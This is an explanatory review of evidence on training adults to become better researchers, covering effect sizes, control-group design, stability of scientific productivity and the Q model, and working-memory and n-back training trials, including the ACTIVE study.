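# What the evidence says about training adults to become substantially better researchers

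## What would count as a substantially better researcher, and how could a study show it?

People have tried to make healthy adults better at intellectual work with memory drills, electrical brain stimulation, stimulant drugs, coaching, doctoral programmes and, in the past few years, AI tools. Psychologists have mostly judged the drills and the drugs by scores on tests taken soon after the treatment ends. It is harder to tell whether a treatment makes someone better at research, which produces results over months and years. The question matters for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend and avoid serious harm, because that field has to find or train its researchers quickly.

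### The parts of research capacity

Research capacity is how much good research a person can produce in a given time. It has at least five parts, and most interventions aim at only one or two of them.

| Part | What it covers | Interventions that aim at it |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Working memory (holding and manipulating information for a few seconds) and fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems without relying on learned knowledge) | Working-memory and brain training, neurofeedback, brain stimulation, drugs, biological enhancement |
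| Domain knowledge | The theories, methods and past results of a field | Courses, doctoral training |
| Technical skill | Programming, mathematics, statistics, laboratory work, writing | Deliberate practice (drilling specific weaknesses with immediate feedback), research placements, AI tools |
| Research taste | Judgement about which questions, hypotheses and experiments are worth pursuing, and when to stop | Mentoring, taught reasoning, forecasting and research-taste exercises |
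| Working time | Hours of effective work on research | Stimulants, better sleep, fewer other duties, AI tools that take over routine tasks |

The rows overlap, since a good mentor passes on technique along with taste, and a stimulant may lengthen the working day without improving any hour of it. But they differ a good deal in how directly a treatment could lead to finished research. A memory drill has to raise ability beyond the drill itself, and the extra ability then has to show up in papers. Extra hours can add to research output much more directly. According to *The Higher-Ed Organizational-Scholar Tension*, academics with enough working time for research publish more, although one study of teaching loads found harm only above 11 hours of teaching a week.

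### Effect sizes

Studies of training usually report a gain as an effect size. The common one is the standardised mean difference (SMD), which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

SMD = (average of trained group − average of comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

Cohen's d and Hedges' g both express an effect in standard deviations. On a reasoning test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, an effect of 0.1 is a gain of 1.5 points, 0.3 is 4.5 points and 1.0 is 15 points. If scores follow a bell curve, those gains would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, 62nd or 84th.

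A small shift in a group's average has a proportionally larger effect at the extremes. *Six-fold over-representation of graduates from prestigious universities does not necessitate unmeritocratic selection* uses a simple model of academic hiring to show that, when the bar is very high, a slight difference in average productivity between two universities' graduates can produce a several-fold difference in how many become faculty. Moving a whole normally distributed group up by 0.3 standard deviations raises the share above a bar two standard deviations over the original average from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent, and multiplies the share above three standard deviations by about 2.6. So an effect that hardly changes the typical researcher could still matter to a field that depends on exceptional work, if the effect is real and also reaches people already near the top.

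A gain on a test can translate into a much smaller gain in research output. Suppose test scores correlate at 0.3 with research output and, generously, that the whole link is causal. Training that raises test scores by 0.3 standard deviations would then raise output by 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 standard deviations, moving the median researcher only to about the 54th percentile.

### Control groups, transfer and retesting

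An effect size depends heavily on the comparison group. A passive control group only takes the tests. An active control group spends the same hours on a different activity that should have no special effect. A sham control group gets an imitation of the treatment, such as a stimulation headset that delivers almost no current, so that people cannot tell whether they are receiving the real treatment.

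An invented example shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. Three groups of 60 adults take a reasoning test with a standard deviation of 6 points, and each group averages 20. A month later they take it again. The group that spent the month on memory drills now averages 23. The passive group averages 21.5, because people tend to do better on a test they have taken before. Compared with this group, the training appears to have an effect of (23 − 21.5) ÷ 6 = 0.25 standard deviations. The active group, which spent the month on a demanding visual-search game that its members also expected to sharpen their minds, averages 22.7. Compared with this group, the training has an effect of only 0.05. The first estimate is larger because the passive comparison removes the gain from repeated testing but not the gain from effort, attention and expecting to improve.

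The hypothetical inflation of 0.20 is at the upper end of real estimates. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, put the placebo effect in working-memory training at 0.15 to 0.20 at most. Some "active" comparison groups do little to remove this effect. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* describes two trials whose comparison groups took classes in software such as Microsoft Excel. A spreadsheet class gives people little reason to expect a better memory score, and the experimenters did not measure participants' expectations.

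Researchers disagree about how much the type of control matters. Au and colleagues pooled earlier meta-analyses, each of which combines the results of many studies into one estimate, and found no meaningful difference between passive and active control groups. Gobet and Sala reply that the pool counted some trials more than once, stopped at 2016, and mixed outcomes that have small placebo effects with outcomes that have larger ones. These are strong objections, but Gobet and Sala also found no placebo effect in video-game training, so how much the type of control matters probably depends on the kind of training. An active control is safer because nobody knows in advance how much it will matter.

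What the test measures matters as much. Near transfer is improvement on untrained tasks that closely resemble the trained one, such as getting better at geometry by studying algebra. Far transfer is improvement on tasks unlike the trained one, such as getting better at Chinese by studying algebra (both examples are from Gobet and Sala). Near transfer is of little use to anyone who hopes to improve research by training general ability, because research doesn't closely resemble training tasks such as recalling which letter appeared three steps ago.

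Single studies can mislead even when they are well designed. Gobet and Sala repeat a demonstration from a statistics textbook in which a computer drew 30 study results from one population with a true correlation of 0.33, using samples that averaged 40 people. The reported correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56, and only 19 were statistically significant. Results appeared stronger in large organisations and among younger workers, a pattern on which a reader could easily build a theory, although the computer had assigned those characteristics at random. Pooling studies averages out that kind of noise but does not remove publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often than null ones. Gobet and Sala estimate this bias at 0.05 to 0.10 in cognitive training, which would be a modest distortion in most fields but is serious where the disputed effects are themselves around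 0.1.

### Selection

Fellowships, doctoral programmes and good departments choose their people, so their researchers may do better because they were stronger when they entered. This is called a selection effect, and from the outside it looks just like a benefit of the programme.

In *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies*, Yan and Ni (2026) followed 11,535 American academics who changed university between 2011 and 2020. In one comparison with colleagues who stayed, the movers published roughly 1.2 to 1.8 more papers a year after the move than at baseline, but their output had been rising before they moved. When Yan and Ni extended each person's earlier trend, output after the move was on average about 3 per cent above it and never more than about 5 per cent above. People who moved to more prestigious places did no better. Extending the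 trend in a straight line may underestimate the effect of moving, because a rise often flattens by itself. But a separate comparison, which matched movers with similar people from the same department, rank and doctoral cohort, also found an effect on output close to zero.

The evidence on surroundings is mixed. *Why so Few, Still?* summarises a matched study of more than 2,400 computer scientists in the five years before and after their first faculty job, in which the place that hired them affected their later productivity more than the place that trained them. Both results could be right, because a first faculty job brings students, money and control of one's time, while an established professor who moves already has most of these. Matching also cannot remove the effect of anything the hiring committee saw that the data set did not record. Random assignment deals with such unrecorded differences,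 so a small randomised trial of a training programme is often better evidence than a large comparison of its graduates with everybody else.

### How unequal scientific output is, and how stable

Researchers differ greatly in how much they publish. Kwiek and Roszka (2024), in *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades*, studied 152,043 Polish scientists and found that the top 1 per cent produced about 10 per cent of national output and the top 10 per cent almost half, with little change over 30 years. They also cite figures showing that the most prolific fifth of Norwegian scientists wrote about half of Norway's output and that 12 per cent of Italian scientists wrote 35 per cent of Italy's. Because output is so uneven, a few people can strongly affect the average in a small trial, and percentiles or logarithms give a fairer picture than raw counts.

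Individual researchers also tend to keep their productivity rank. *Quantifying lifetime productivity changes* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2024) traced 320,564 scientists in 38 countries who had been publishing for at least 25 years. Of those in the most productive tenth of their field in mid-career, 52 per cent had also been in the top tenth early in their careers, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance. Only 162 of 32,063, about 0.5 per cent, had risen from the bottom tenth. The sample excludes everyone who quit, and the measure weights papers by the prestige of the journal, which may partly reward an established name. Even so, nearly half of the mid-career top tenth had not been in the top tenth early on, and most of these had started just below it.

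Some of what looks like individual capacity in a researcher's output comes from collaboration, but stable personal differences remain. In *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) estimated each person's contribution by modelling the joint output of each pair of co-authors as the sum of two personal rates. Among 198,202 mid-career researchers, the number of papers a person had published correlated at 0.70 with their number of highly productive co-authors, but at only 0.21 with their own estimated rate. Personal rates also varied far less between researchers than raw paper counts did. After the same adjustment, researchers still differed widely in their estimated share of highly cited papers, and those with high personal estimates were more likely than chance to still have them ten years later.

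### The Q model

Paper counts leave open whether some people's papers are consistently better. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, took up this question with citation records for 2,887 physicists who had each published for at least 20 years. They first found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of that person's papers, which they call the random-impact rule. Yet pure luck did not fit the data. If every paper were a draw from the same lottery, physicists would differ only in how many tickets they bought, whereas the people with one very highly cited paper tended to have well-cited other papers too. So Sinatra and colleagues added a personal factor:

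citations to a paper = the scientist's personal factor × the luck of the project

c₁₀ = Qᵢ × p

Here c₁₀ is the number of citations a paper has after ten years, Qᵢ is a fixed number for scientist i, and p is the potential of the project, drawn from the same distribution for everyone. Q is estimated by averaging the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts, subtracting the average of log p across all papers, and taking the exponential of the result. Because the method averages logarithms, one very highly cited paper has little effect on the estimate.

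In this model, luck accounts for most of the variation in log citations between papers. The fitted variances are 0.21 for log Q, the personal factor, and 0.93 for log p, the luck factor, so Q accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation. A high Q is still a large advantage over a career. A physicist one standard deviation above average in log Q collects about 1.6 times as many citations per paper as an average one. Someone with a Q of 1.2 must write at least 100 papers to expect the most cited one to reach 30 citations, while a colleague with a Q of 10 and the same number of papers can expect one with 250.

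The most important finding for training is that Q changed little. Sinatra and colleagues tracked it through each career and found that its fluctuations were no larger than chance would produce for about 75 per cent of the physicists, and only slightly larger for the others. They also took 823 people who had written at least 50 papers and compared Q between the first and second halves of each person's papers. For 95.1 per cent, the difference was within the range that shuffling the order of the papers would give.

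This test is weaker than it looks because it can miss a large improvement in one physicist's work. With 25 papers in each half of a career and as much luck as the model assumes, a rough calculation suggests that Q would have to change by about 70 per cent to stand out from the noise. A physicist whose Q rose by one standard deviation, or about 60 per cent, would more often than not appear unchanged. The absence of any general upward drift is better evidence, because if twenty years of ordinary experience reliably made physicists' papers more influential, the averages should rise, and they do not.

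*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) later challenged this constancy by examining when a person's best works occur relative to one another. Among 20,040 scientists, the two most-cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to come back to back as expected by chance. This pattern fits a model in which performance jumps to a higher level for a while and then falls back. By that model, 90 per cent of scientists had at least one such streak, typically lasting about 3.7 years, during which they did not publish more papers than usual. Because the streaks start at random points, each hit still looks randomly timed when taken alone. The streaks mean that the same person can do markedly more influential work for several years, though nobody in the study tried to cause one.

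Incentives also affect research output. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 American faculty for five years either side of tenure, the decision that gives an academic a permanent job. Publication rates climbed steeply and usually peaked just before the decision, whether it came six or fourteen years after the doctorate. After tenure, a smaller share of their papers ranked among the most-cited 5 per cent in their field. Their most-cited paper tended to come early, so the random-impact rule failed for this group. The rule held for a comparison group of researchers outside the tenure track.

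What Q measures is less clear. Sinatra and colleagues concede that its origin is unknown and that the mathematics would be the same if it reflected a scientist's education, institution or field. Leaving out any single collaborator changed Q little, but this doesn't show that a scientist's whole network doesn't matter. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, tested the idea on programmers who publish software packages, counting how many other packages depended on each work. They separated a permanent personal factor, which links even works far apart in a career, from momentum, which fades. The permanent factor accounted for about a fifth of the persistence in their main analysis, but for 35 or 100 per cent when they left out a stretch of interpolated data, so the division is unsettled. They interpret the factor as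 "positional advantage", a mixture of skill, visibility and standing.

The physicist M. V. Simkin goes further, doubting that Q has much to do with quality. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, had extended the model to films, music and books. Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, pointed out that in their data the number of ratings a book received was almost unrelated to how highly readers rated it (a correlation of 0.022). For the physicists, he estimated a correlation of only 0.19 between having a top Q and winning a Nobel Prize. That somewhat understates the link, since by his count five of the 25 physicists with the highest Q were laureates, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. His other objections are stronger. *The correlation coefficient between citation metrics and winning a Nobel or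 Abel Prize* (2021) notes that Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, is not among the 100,000 most-cited scientists. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) presents a model in which authors copy references from one another's papers. This model can also produce consistently well-cited scientists without any difference in talent. Because citations track research quality only loosely, a training study that relied on them alone would be a weak test of whether researchers had improved.

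### Stability is not proof against training

Career records do not show that a researcher's capacity is fixed by the time a career begins. They describe people under ordinary conditions and include almost no one who received an effective treatment, if one exists, so they cannot show how such a person would fare. Similarly, a short-sighted adult's unaided eyesight may stay much the same for decades, even though glasses would let that person see clearly.

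The inference has a second gap, because productivity tenths are ranks, and ranks can stay the same while everyone improves. If every physicist learned a better statistical method in the same year, output might rise across the field without changing anyone's rank. Individual paths also vary more than a stable ranking suggests. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) reports that 41.9 per cent of faculty had their most productive year within the first six years, while others had theirs in the most recent year on record.

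Stability does support the narrower conclusion that changing university or publishing for another decade seldom moves a researcher from the ordinary range to the top. An intervention that did so would have to provide something normal careers do not, so a claim that one works this well needs direct evidence.

### The yardstick

The right measure is a lasting gain in research output, or in research quality as rated by experts who do not know who received the treatment. Higher test scores are a reason to run a study of those outcomes but cannot replace it. A study that counts papers also needs to check their quality, because people can publish more by publishing thinner work. The gain should last at least long enough for a researcher to finish a project or two after the treatment ends. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations on research would be welcome but hard to notice in any one person. An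 effect near 1.0, which would move a median researcher to the 84th percentile, would be clearly substantial.

Such a study is feasible but demanding, and the variances in the Q model give a rough idea of how many people it would need. Suppose a trial scores each researcher by the average log citations of five papers. It would need about 30 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 60 per cent rise in citations per paper, and about 190 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a 20 per cent rise. The citations would then take years to arrive. Blind ratings would shorten the wait, but raters disagree, which adds noise. A trial with 20 people in each group would miss a 20 per cent rise more than four times in five, so a null result would be very weak evidence that the training does not work.

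## Does working-memory training or other brain training improve reasoning?

Working-memory training is the most studied attempt to raise general ability in adults. People practise a memory task on a computer, usually for about half an hour a day over several weeks, and the task gets harder as they get better. The trials end with cognitive tests, so they can show whether the practice improves reasoning but not whether it makes people better researchers.

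### Why the idea was plausible

People who can hold more in mind also tend to reason better. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) reviews several decades of this evidence. Across 86 samples, working memory and intelligence correlated at 0.48 on average. When researchers combined several tests of each ability, which removes much of the measurement error, the estimates were 0.72 and 0.85.

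There is also an obvious way that working-memory training could improve reasoning. Most of the trials measure fluid intelligence with matrix problems, which show a grid of abstract patterns with one missing. The solver has to keep one rule in mind, such as that the shapes rotate from left to right, while looking for a second rule that runs from top to bottom. If people fail the harder problems because their working memory is too small, enlarging it should help with many kinds of reasoning, including kinds they have never practised.

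A correlation cannot establish this, because something else, such as motivation, might raise both scores. Hagemann and colleagues tested for a causal link by interfering with working memory. They had 60 people solve matrix problems while doing one of four secondary tasks, each designed to occupy a different part of working memory. Occupying the central executive, which directs attention and manipulates what a person is holding in mind, lowered reasoning scores and explained 15 per cent of their variance. In a second experiment, the same interference explained 40 per cent of the variance in working-memory test scores. Working memory therefore seems to contribute to reasoning, but much else does too.

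The experiment also shows only that reducing available working memory does harm, not that increasing a normal working memory would help or that practice can increase it. Redick, Shipstead and colleagues (2013), in *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, add that working memory and fluid intelligence share roughly half their variance, so training could improve the part of working memory that is unrelated to reasoning.

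### The dual n-back task

The best-known training task is the dual n-back. In the version that Redick and colleagues used, a square appears for half a second in one of eight positions on a screen while a voice speaks a letter. The player then has two and a half seconds to respond before the next pair arrives. If the square is where it was n steps earlier, the player presses a key with the left index finger. If the letter is the same as n steps earlier, the player presses a key with the right. A short run with n = 2 might go like this:

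| Step | Square | Letter | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top left | K | None |
| 2 | Bottom right | T | None |
| 3 | Top left | R | Left key (same square as step 1) |
| 4 | Top right | T | Right key (same letter as step 2) |
| 5 | Top left | R | Both keys (both match step 3) |
| 6 | Bottom left | R | None (the R came one step earlier, not two) |

The player has to keep two running lists, compare each new item with the right entry, and resist near misses like the one at step 6. After each block of about 20 steps, the program raises n by one if accuracy was above 90 per cent and lowers it by one if accuracy was below 70 per cent, so the task stays hard for everybody. A session has 20 blocks and lasts around half an hour.

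The task was a reasonable choice for trying to raise intelligence, since people who do well on it also tend to score well on fluid intelligence tests. Oddly, it correlates less strongly with other working-memory tests than with fluid intelligence tests, which leaves some doubt about what improves when a person gets better at it.

### The 2008 result and the attempts to repeat it

Interest in the task grew rapidly after Jaeggi, Buschkuehl and colleagues (2008) reported, in *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory*, that practising it raised scores on an intelligence test quite unlike the training. Volunteers practised for about 25 minutes a day over 8, 12, 17 or 19 days, while comparison groups only took the tests. The trained groups improved more on matrix problems, and those who trained for longer gained more. Redick and colleagues put the effect at 0.68 standard deviations,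 which at face value is about ten IQ points for a few hours of practice.

The design was much weaker than the headline number suggests because, as Redick and colleagues explain, the result averages four separate experiments, some with as few as seven or eight people in a group. The 8-day experiment used a different matrix test from the other three, and the 19-day experiment gave people twenty minutes for the test, while the 12-day and 17-day experiments gave them ten. Neither the 8-day nor the 12-day group improved significantly more than its controls. The apparent benefit of more training therefore comes from comparing small experiments that also differed in several other ways. Jaeggi and colleagues reported comparisons only with passive control groups, although the 8-day experiment had also included an active one.

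A 2010 follow-up by Jaeggi's group used larger samples and gave every trainee 20 sessions. The 25 people who did the dual n-back gained 0.98 standard deviations on one matrix test, compared with 0.10 for an untrained group. On a second matrix test, the trained group gained 0.49 and the untrained group 0.29, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two tests measure nearly the same skill, so their results should have agreed more closely if that skill had improved.

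Redick and colleagues then ran a more demanding trial, comparing 24 young adults who completed 20 sessions of dual n-back with 29 who completed 20 sessions of visual search and 20 who did no training. The visual search group had to find an F among Es and tilted Ts and report whether it faced left or right, and their task also got harder as they improved. Earlier studies of more than 500 people had found no link between this kind of search and working-memory capacity, so it made a good placebo. The two training groups reported similar effort and enjoyment. Everyone took 17 tests at the start, in the middle and at the end, including eight of fluid intelligence, three of multitasking and two of working memory.

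Both groups got much better at what they practised. The three groups' improvements did not differ significantly on any of the 17 tests, or when the tests were combined into broader abilities. Hagemann and colleagues note that the n-back group's average fell on six of the eight fluid intelligence tests. Yet ten of the 23 people in that group said the study had changed how they carried out their daily activities, compared with five of 49 in the other two groups. One reported getting better at multitasking, but the trial found no benefit on any of its three multitasking measures. Testimonials from people who enjoy brain training are therefore poor evidence that it works.

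Because of dropouts, assignment to groups in the trial was not fully random. Three of the fluid intelligence tests were also so short that many people scored near the maximum before training, though leaving those tests out did not change the result. The larger limitation is the trial's small size. The trial had a good chance of detecting effects as large as those in the early reports, but a rough calculation suggests that comparing 24 people with 20 would miss a true effect of 0.2 on any one test more than 80% of the time.

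Other trials also found no improvement in reasoning. Redick and colleagues describe one by Seidler and colleagues (2010) in which 29 people did dual n-back and 27 answered vocabulary and general-knowledge questions. After at least 17 sessions, the n-back group was no better on two matrix tests or on verbal analogies, although it did better on one other memory task. Hagemann and colleagues review a six-group trial in which performance on the n-back rose by 34 per cent after 8 days and 44 per cent after 20, but training had no effect on matrix problems. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* compares 20 sessions of dual n-back with 20 sessions of tracking moving objects. Both groups kept their skill at the trained task for at least six months, but neither did better than an untrained group on anything else.

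### Why the pooled results disagree

A typical trial of cognitive training has about 20 people in each group, which is too few to detect a small effect reliably. Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations four times out of five takes about 175 per group. Researchers on both sides of the debate therefore pooled trials in meta-analyses, and for a while they reached opposite conclusions.

*Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (Au and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis favourable to training, pooled 20 studies of n-back training in healthy people aged 18 to 50. It found a small but statistically significant gain in fluid intelligence. The gain was 0.24 standard deviations, or between three and four IQ points.

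Critics who re-analysed much the same set of trials found an effect of 0.13. When they kept only the trials with active control groups, the effect fell to 0.09, with a margin of error from about −0.07 to 0.25. An earlier meta-analysis by Melby-Lervåg and Hulme, cited by Redick and colleagues, covered more kinds of memory training. Its average effect on nonverbal ability was 0.38 in the 12 comparisons with untreated control groups and zero in the 10 with active control groups.

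Trials with passive controls reported larger effects than trials with active controls, which suggests that much of the gain is a placebo effect. Defenders of the training have a better reply to this than critics sometimes acknowledge. They argue that if expectation were responsible, active control groups should improve more than passive ones. In their data the passive groups improved slightly more, by 0.28 standard deviations between the two tests against 0.08. The trials with passive controls reported larger effects because their trained groups did unusually well. Those trials also differed in other ways, such as paying participants less and taking place more often outside the United States. Trials were not randomly assigned a type of control, so the defenders say that the type of control may be only a marker for some other difference.

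They also compared the two kinds of control group in four trials that had both, and found almost no difference (−0.02). But this estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence. Its margin of error is about 0.3 either way, which is wide enough to include Gobet and Sala's estimate of the placebo effect in this kind of training, 0.15 to 0.20 at most.

Part of the disagreement is about which comparisons to count. The critics extracted 39 from the literature, and the defenders extracted 24. In one case the critics counted the same control group three times, once for each version of the training, while the defenders excluded it because its members had also been practising a memory task. The critics also included a large study that had not used the n-back. The defenders seem to be right on these points, and the correct figure for that set of trials may well be above 0.13.

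This argument does not seem to support the training, because if an unknown feature of the passively controlled trials produces the gains, there is no particular reason to credit the memory practice. The larger body of evidence is also less favorable. In *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (2016), Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme pooled 87 publications with 145 comparisons.

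Across these studies, gains shrink steeply as tasks become less like the trained one. Hagemann and colleagues read the same analysis as showing gains of about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks almost identical to the trained one, about 0.3 on other working-memory tasks, and less than 0.1 on reasoning, reading and arithmetic. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme found no convincing evidence of far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks unlike the trained one, when trained groups were compared with treated control groups. They also found that trials with bigger gains in working memory did not have bigger gains in far transfer, which is hard to explain if better working memory improves reasoning.

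A later second-order meta-analysis, which pools whole meta-analyses, covered working-memory training in children, adults and older people, as well as video games, music lessons, chess and exercise games. Far transfer was small or absent in the raw averages. When the analysts kept only comparisons with active controls and corrected for publication bias, far transfer was zero, and results varied between programmes and age groups no more than chance would produce.

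Results for working memory itself are more encouraging. *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (Syed, Lum and colleagues, 2024) combined six meta-analyses of randomised trials in people aged 18 to 55 and found an average improvement of 0.335 standard deviations. Computer training did no better than mindfulness, video games or physical activity. Syed and colleagues expect a gain of this size to bring little benefit in everyday thinking.

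Even if defenders of n-back training are right that it raises fluid intelligence by 0.24 standard deviations, research output would rise by only about 0.07 standard deviations under the generous assumptions of the earlier example.

### What the practice changes

People who train on the n-back get much better at it. Malinovitch, Jakoby and Ahissar (2020), in *Training-induced improvement in working memory tasks results from switching to efficient strategies*, investigated what they learn, partly by practising the task themselves and comparing notes.

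If a player in a 3-back task is holding the letters D, S, R, in the order they arrived, and a B appears, most beginners compare the B with the oldest letter, D, then drop the D and shift the others along to hold S, R, B. Every new letter then changes all three places in memory. In the efficient method, the player compares the B with the D in first place and overwrites only that letter, giving B, S, R. The player compares the next letter with the S in second place and the one after that with the R in third place, then returns to the first. Only one place changes at each step, however large n is.

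Malinovitch and colleagues taught the same method for a task with positions on a screen. Fourteen people did one session without instruction, then watched an eight-minute video before each of two further sessions. By the end they performed as well as 14 people who had trained for 40 sessions without being taught a strategy. Weekly questionnaires showed that the successful learners in the 40-session group had worked out the same method themselves, and that their scores improved when they did. An earlier study of the 40-session group had found no transfer to other working-memory tasks.

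This explains how someone can improve by several standard deviations without gaining a larger working memory, and why gains are largest on tasks that resemble the trained one, where a learned trick still works. Similarly, a person who learns the trick for multiplying by 11 does those sums much faster but is no better at dividing by 7. *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence* (Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues) found this pattern with a different exercise, in which people memorise items while doing another task. Practice helped on similar tasks with new materials but did not improve fluid intelligence.

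The experiment is limited because Malinovitch and colleagues took the 40-session group from an earlier study instead of randomly assigning people to the two groups. The groups' equal scores also do not prove that the long training only taught the strategy. Redick and colleagues had asked their trainees about strategies and found no systematic link with performance, although the tips their trainees volunteered, such as grouping items in threes, do not clearly describe the one-place method.

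Brain scans offer another way to look for a change in capacity. In *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects in cognition*, Ripp, Emch and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 55 healthy people aged 50 to 64 to eight weeks of either n-back training that adapted to their performance or similar tasks that stayed easy. Both groups practised at home for 20 minutes, four times a week. The adaptive training produced no advantage on other memory tests, on attention or on matrix problems. Scans before and after showed no difference in white matter, in the brain's use of glucose, or in how activity in different regions rose and fell together. With 27 or 28 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only fairly large effects, so it could have missed small changes in the brain. But its results don't support the idea that the training builds capacity that reasoning tests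 fail to detect.

### Would more training help, or different people?

One reply that supporters of the training give to the null results is that the courses were too short. Twenty sessions amount to perhaps 12 hours, far less than people spend learning mathematics or a language.

Too little training does not seem to explain the lack of benefit, because longer courses should then show at least the beginnings of one. Redick and colleagues tested the same people after 10 and 20 sessions and saw no rise in fluid intelligence. The six-group trial found no benefit after 8 days or after 20, and the 40 sessions in the study by Malinovitch and colleagues did not even improve performance on other memory tasks. *Cognitive and Psychological Transfer Effects of Length-Dependent Working Memory Training* (Padulo, Cascone and colleagues, 2026) compared three one-hour sessions with 18 in healthy older adults,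 and the gains that grew with the number of sessions were specific to the kind of task trained. Hagemann and colleagues mention some promising early results from longer programmes that mix many tasks, but also a five-week programme of that sort which failed. Hundreds of hours of varied practice might conceivably improve reasoning even though 20 hours of n-back does not, but the existing trials provide little evidence on this, and a researcher would have to weigh those hours against learning something directly useful.

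The other reply is that training works for some people, but this is hidden in the averages. Trainees certainly differ in how they respond. One of Redick and colleagues' trainees reached n = 10 on the n-back, while another never got past 4. In a 2011 study of children, Jaeggi and colleagues found no overall effect on fluid intelligence, but when they split the trained children by how much they had improved at the n-back, the half that improved more showed transfer. *Working memory training shows immediate and long-term effects on cognitive performance*, another study of children, made the same split and found no such effect.

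Splitting people by how well they responded also undoes the random assignment. Those who improve most may already be brighter or more motivated, and might have gained more on the reasoning test anyway. *Enhancing Intelligence* reports that progress on the dual n-back correlates with reasoning ability. In a convincing test, researchers would predict who should benefit, then randomise those people to training or another activity. The defenders suggest that people with weaker cognitive abilities might gain more than the university students who took part in most trials. Even if that is true, it would be little help to researchers, who are mostly former university students with strong abilities.

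### Commercial programmes

Companies began selling brain training well before researchers had established whether it works. According to Redick and colleagues, at least three commercial products included the dual n-back by 2012, and Lumosity, one of the best known, was telling customers that its exercises improved memory, attention and problem-solving.

Independent tests have been less favourable. Redick and colleagues list the brain-training study by Owen and colleagues (2010) among the published trials that found no significant transfer to reasoning or intelligence. Malinovitch and colleagues cite a review by Simons and colleagues (2016), which observed that far transfer appears mainly in studies without active control groups. In research on older people, *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* describes some positive transfer results and several studies with none.

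Paradela (2025), in *Cogmed cognitive training for working memory*, pooled 11 randomised trials in adults of Cogmed, a commercial programme of working-memory exercises. Training improved verbal and visual working memory immediately after the course, but the difference was no longer significant in tests during the next two months. Between two and six months, there was a small benefit for verbal working memory and none for visual. A real improvement would not normally disappear and then return, so the later result probably reflects which trials tested people at which time. The main outcomes were working-memory scores, so even the immediate gains are not evidence that Cogmed improves reasoning.

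### The ACTIVE trial and its relevance to working-age adults

The most impressive result for any brain training comes from ACTIVE, a trial of older people. Willis and Rebok's (2019) *Overview of the ACTIVE Study at 20 Years* reports that it enrolled 2,802 Americans aged 65 to 94 with normal cognition to find out whether training could help them stay independent. Participants were randomly assigned to memory, reasoning or speed training, or to a group that received none. *Chronic pain and subjective memory problems are dynamic risk factors* describes the training. The memory group learned mnemonic techniques, the reasoning group practised finding the pattern in a series, and the speed group searched for objects on a screen as the scenes grew more complex and appeared for less time. Each trained group had ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks. A random subset of those who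 had completed at least eight sessions received four more about a year later and another four about three years after the start.

The benefits lasted remarkably long for a six-week course, but they were mostly confined to what each group had practised. According to *Alzheimer's disease prevention*, the reasoning and speed groups were still better at the abilities they had trained after ten years, and all three groups reported less decline in managing daily life. The reasoning result is near transfer, because that group had learned to solve series problems and the tests used more of the same kind.

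At ten years, people in the speed group were 29 per cent less likely to have developed dementia, though *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population* gives a p-value of 0.049, just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 20-year follow-up used records for 2,021 of the participants from Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme for older people, according to the medical outlet ReachMD. Speed training was the only one of the three types of training associated with a lower rate of dementia diagnosis, which was 25 per cent lower, according to NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026). Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence Up To 20 Years* (2026) specifies that the people with the lower risk had also come back for the later sessions.

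The comparison may have favoured the training group, because only people who had attended at least eight of the first ten sessions could receive the extra ones. People who attend reliably may be healthier than those who do not, and the control group included both. This selection effect cannot fully explain the benefit, since the memory and reasoning groups had the same attendance rule and showed no such benefit. But one favourable result among several comparisons could also be partly luck. The control group also had no activity or social contact to match the training. A delay in dementia is plausible on this evidence and would be very valuable, but another trial is needed to confirm it.

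The finding has almost no bearing on a 35-year-old researcher's next ten years. Dementia is rare at that age, and a treatment that postpones it does not necessarily improve a healthy brain. Gross, Rebok and Boot, who study ACTIVE, write in *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training* (2019) that cognitive training usually fails to transfer to untrained abilities or to everyday functioning.

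The most favourable direct evidence from people of working age is Zhu, Arunogiri and colleagues' *Cognitive Training During Midlife* (2025), a meta-analysis of eight articles on several kinds of training in healthy middle-aged adults. It found improvements of 0.16 standard deviations in working memory, 0.22 in verbal memory and 0.48 in executive function, the abilities people use to plan and to control their attention. The executive function estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 0.08 to 0.87. The meta-analysis measured change from before training to immediately after it, so the improvements may include gains from retesting.

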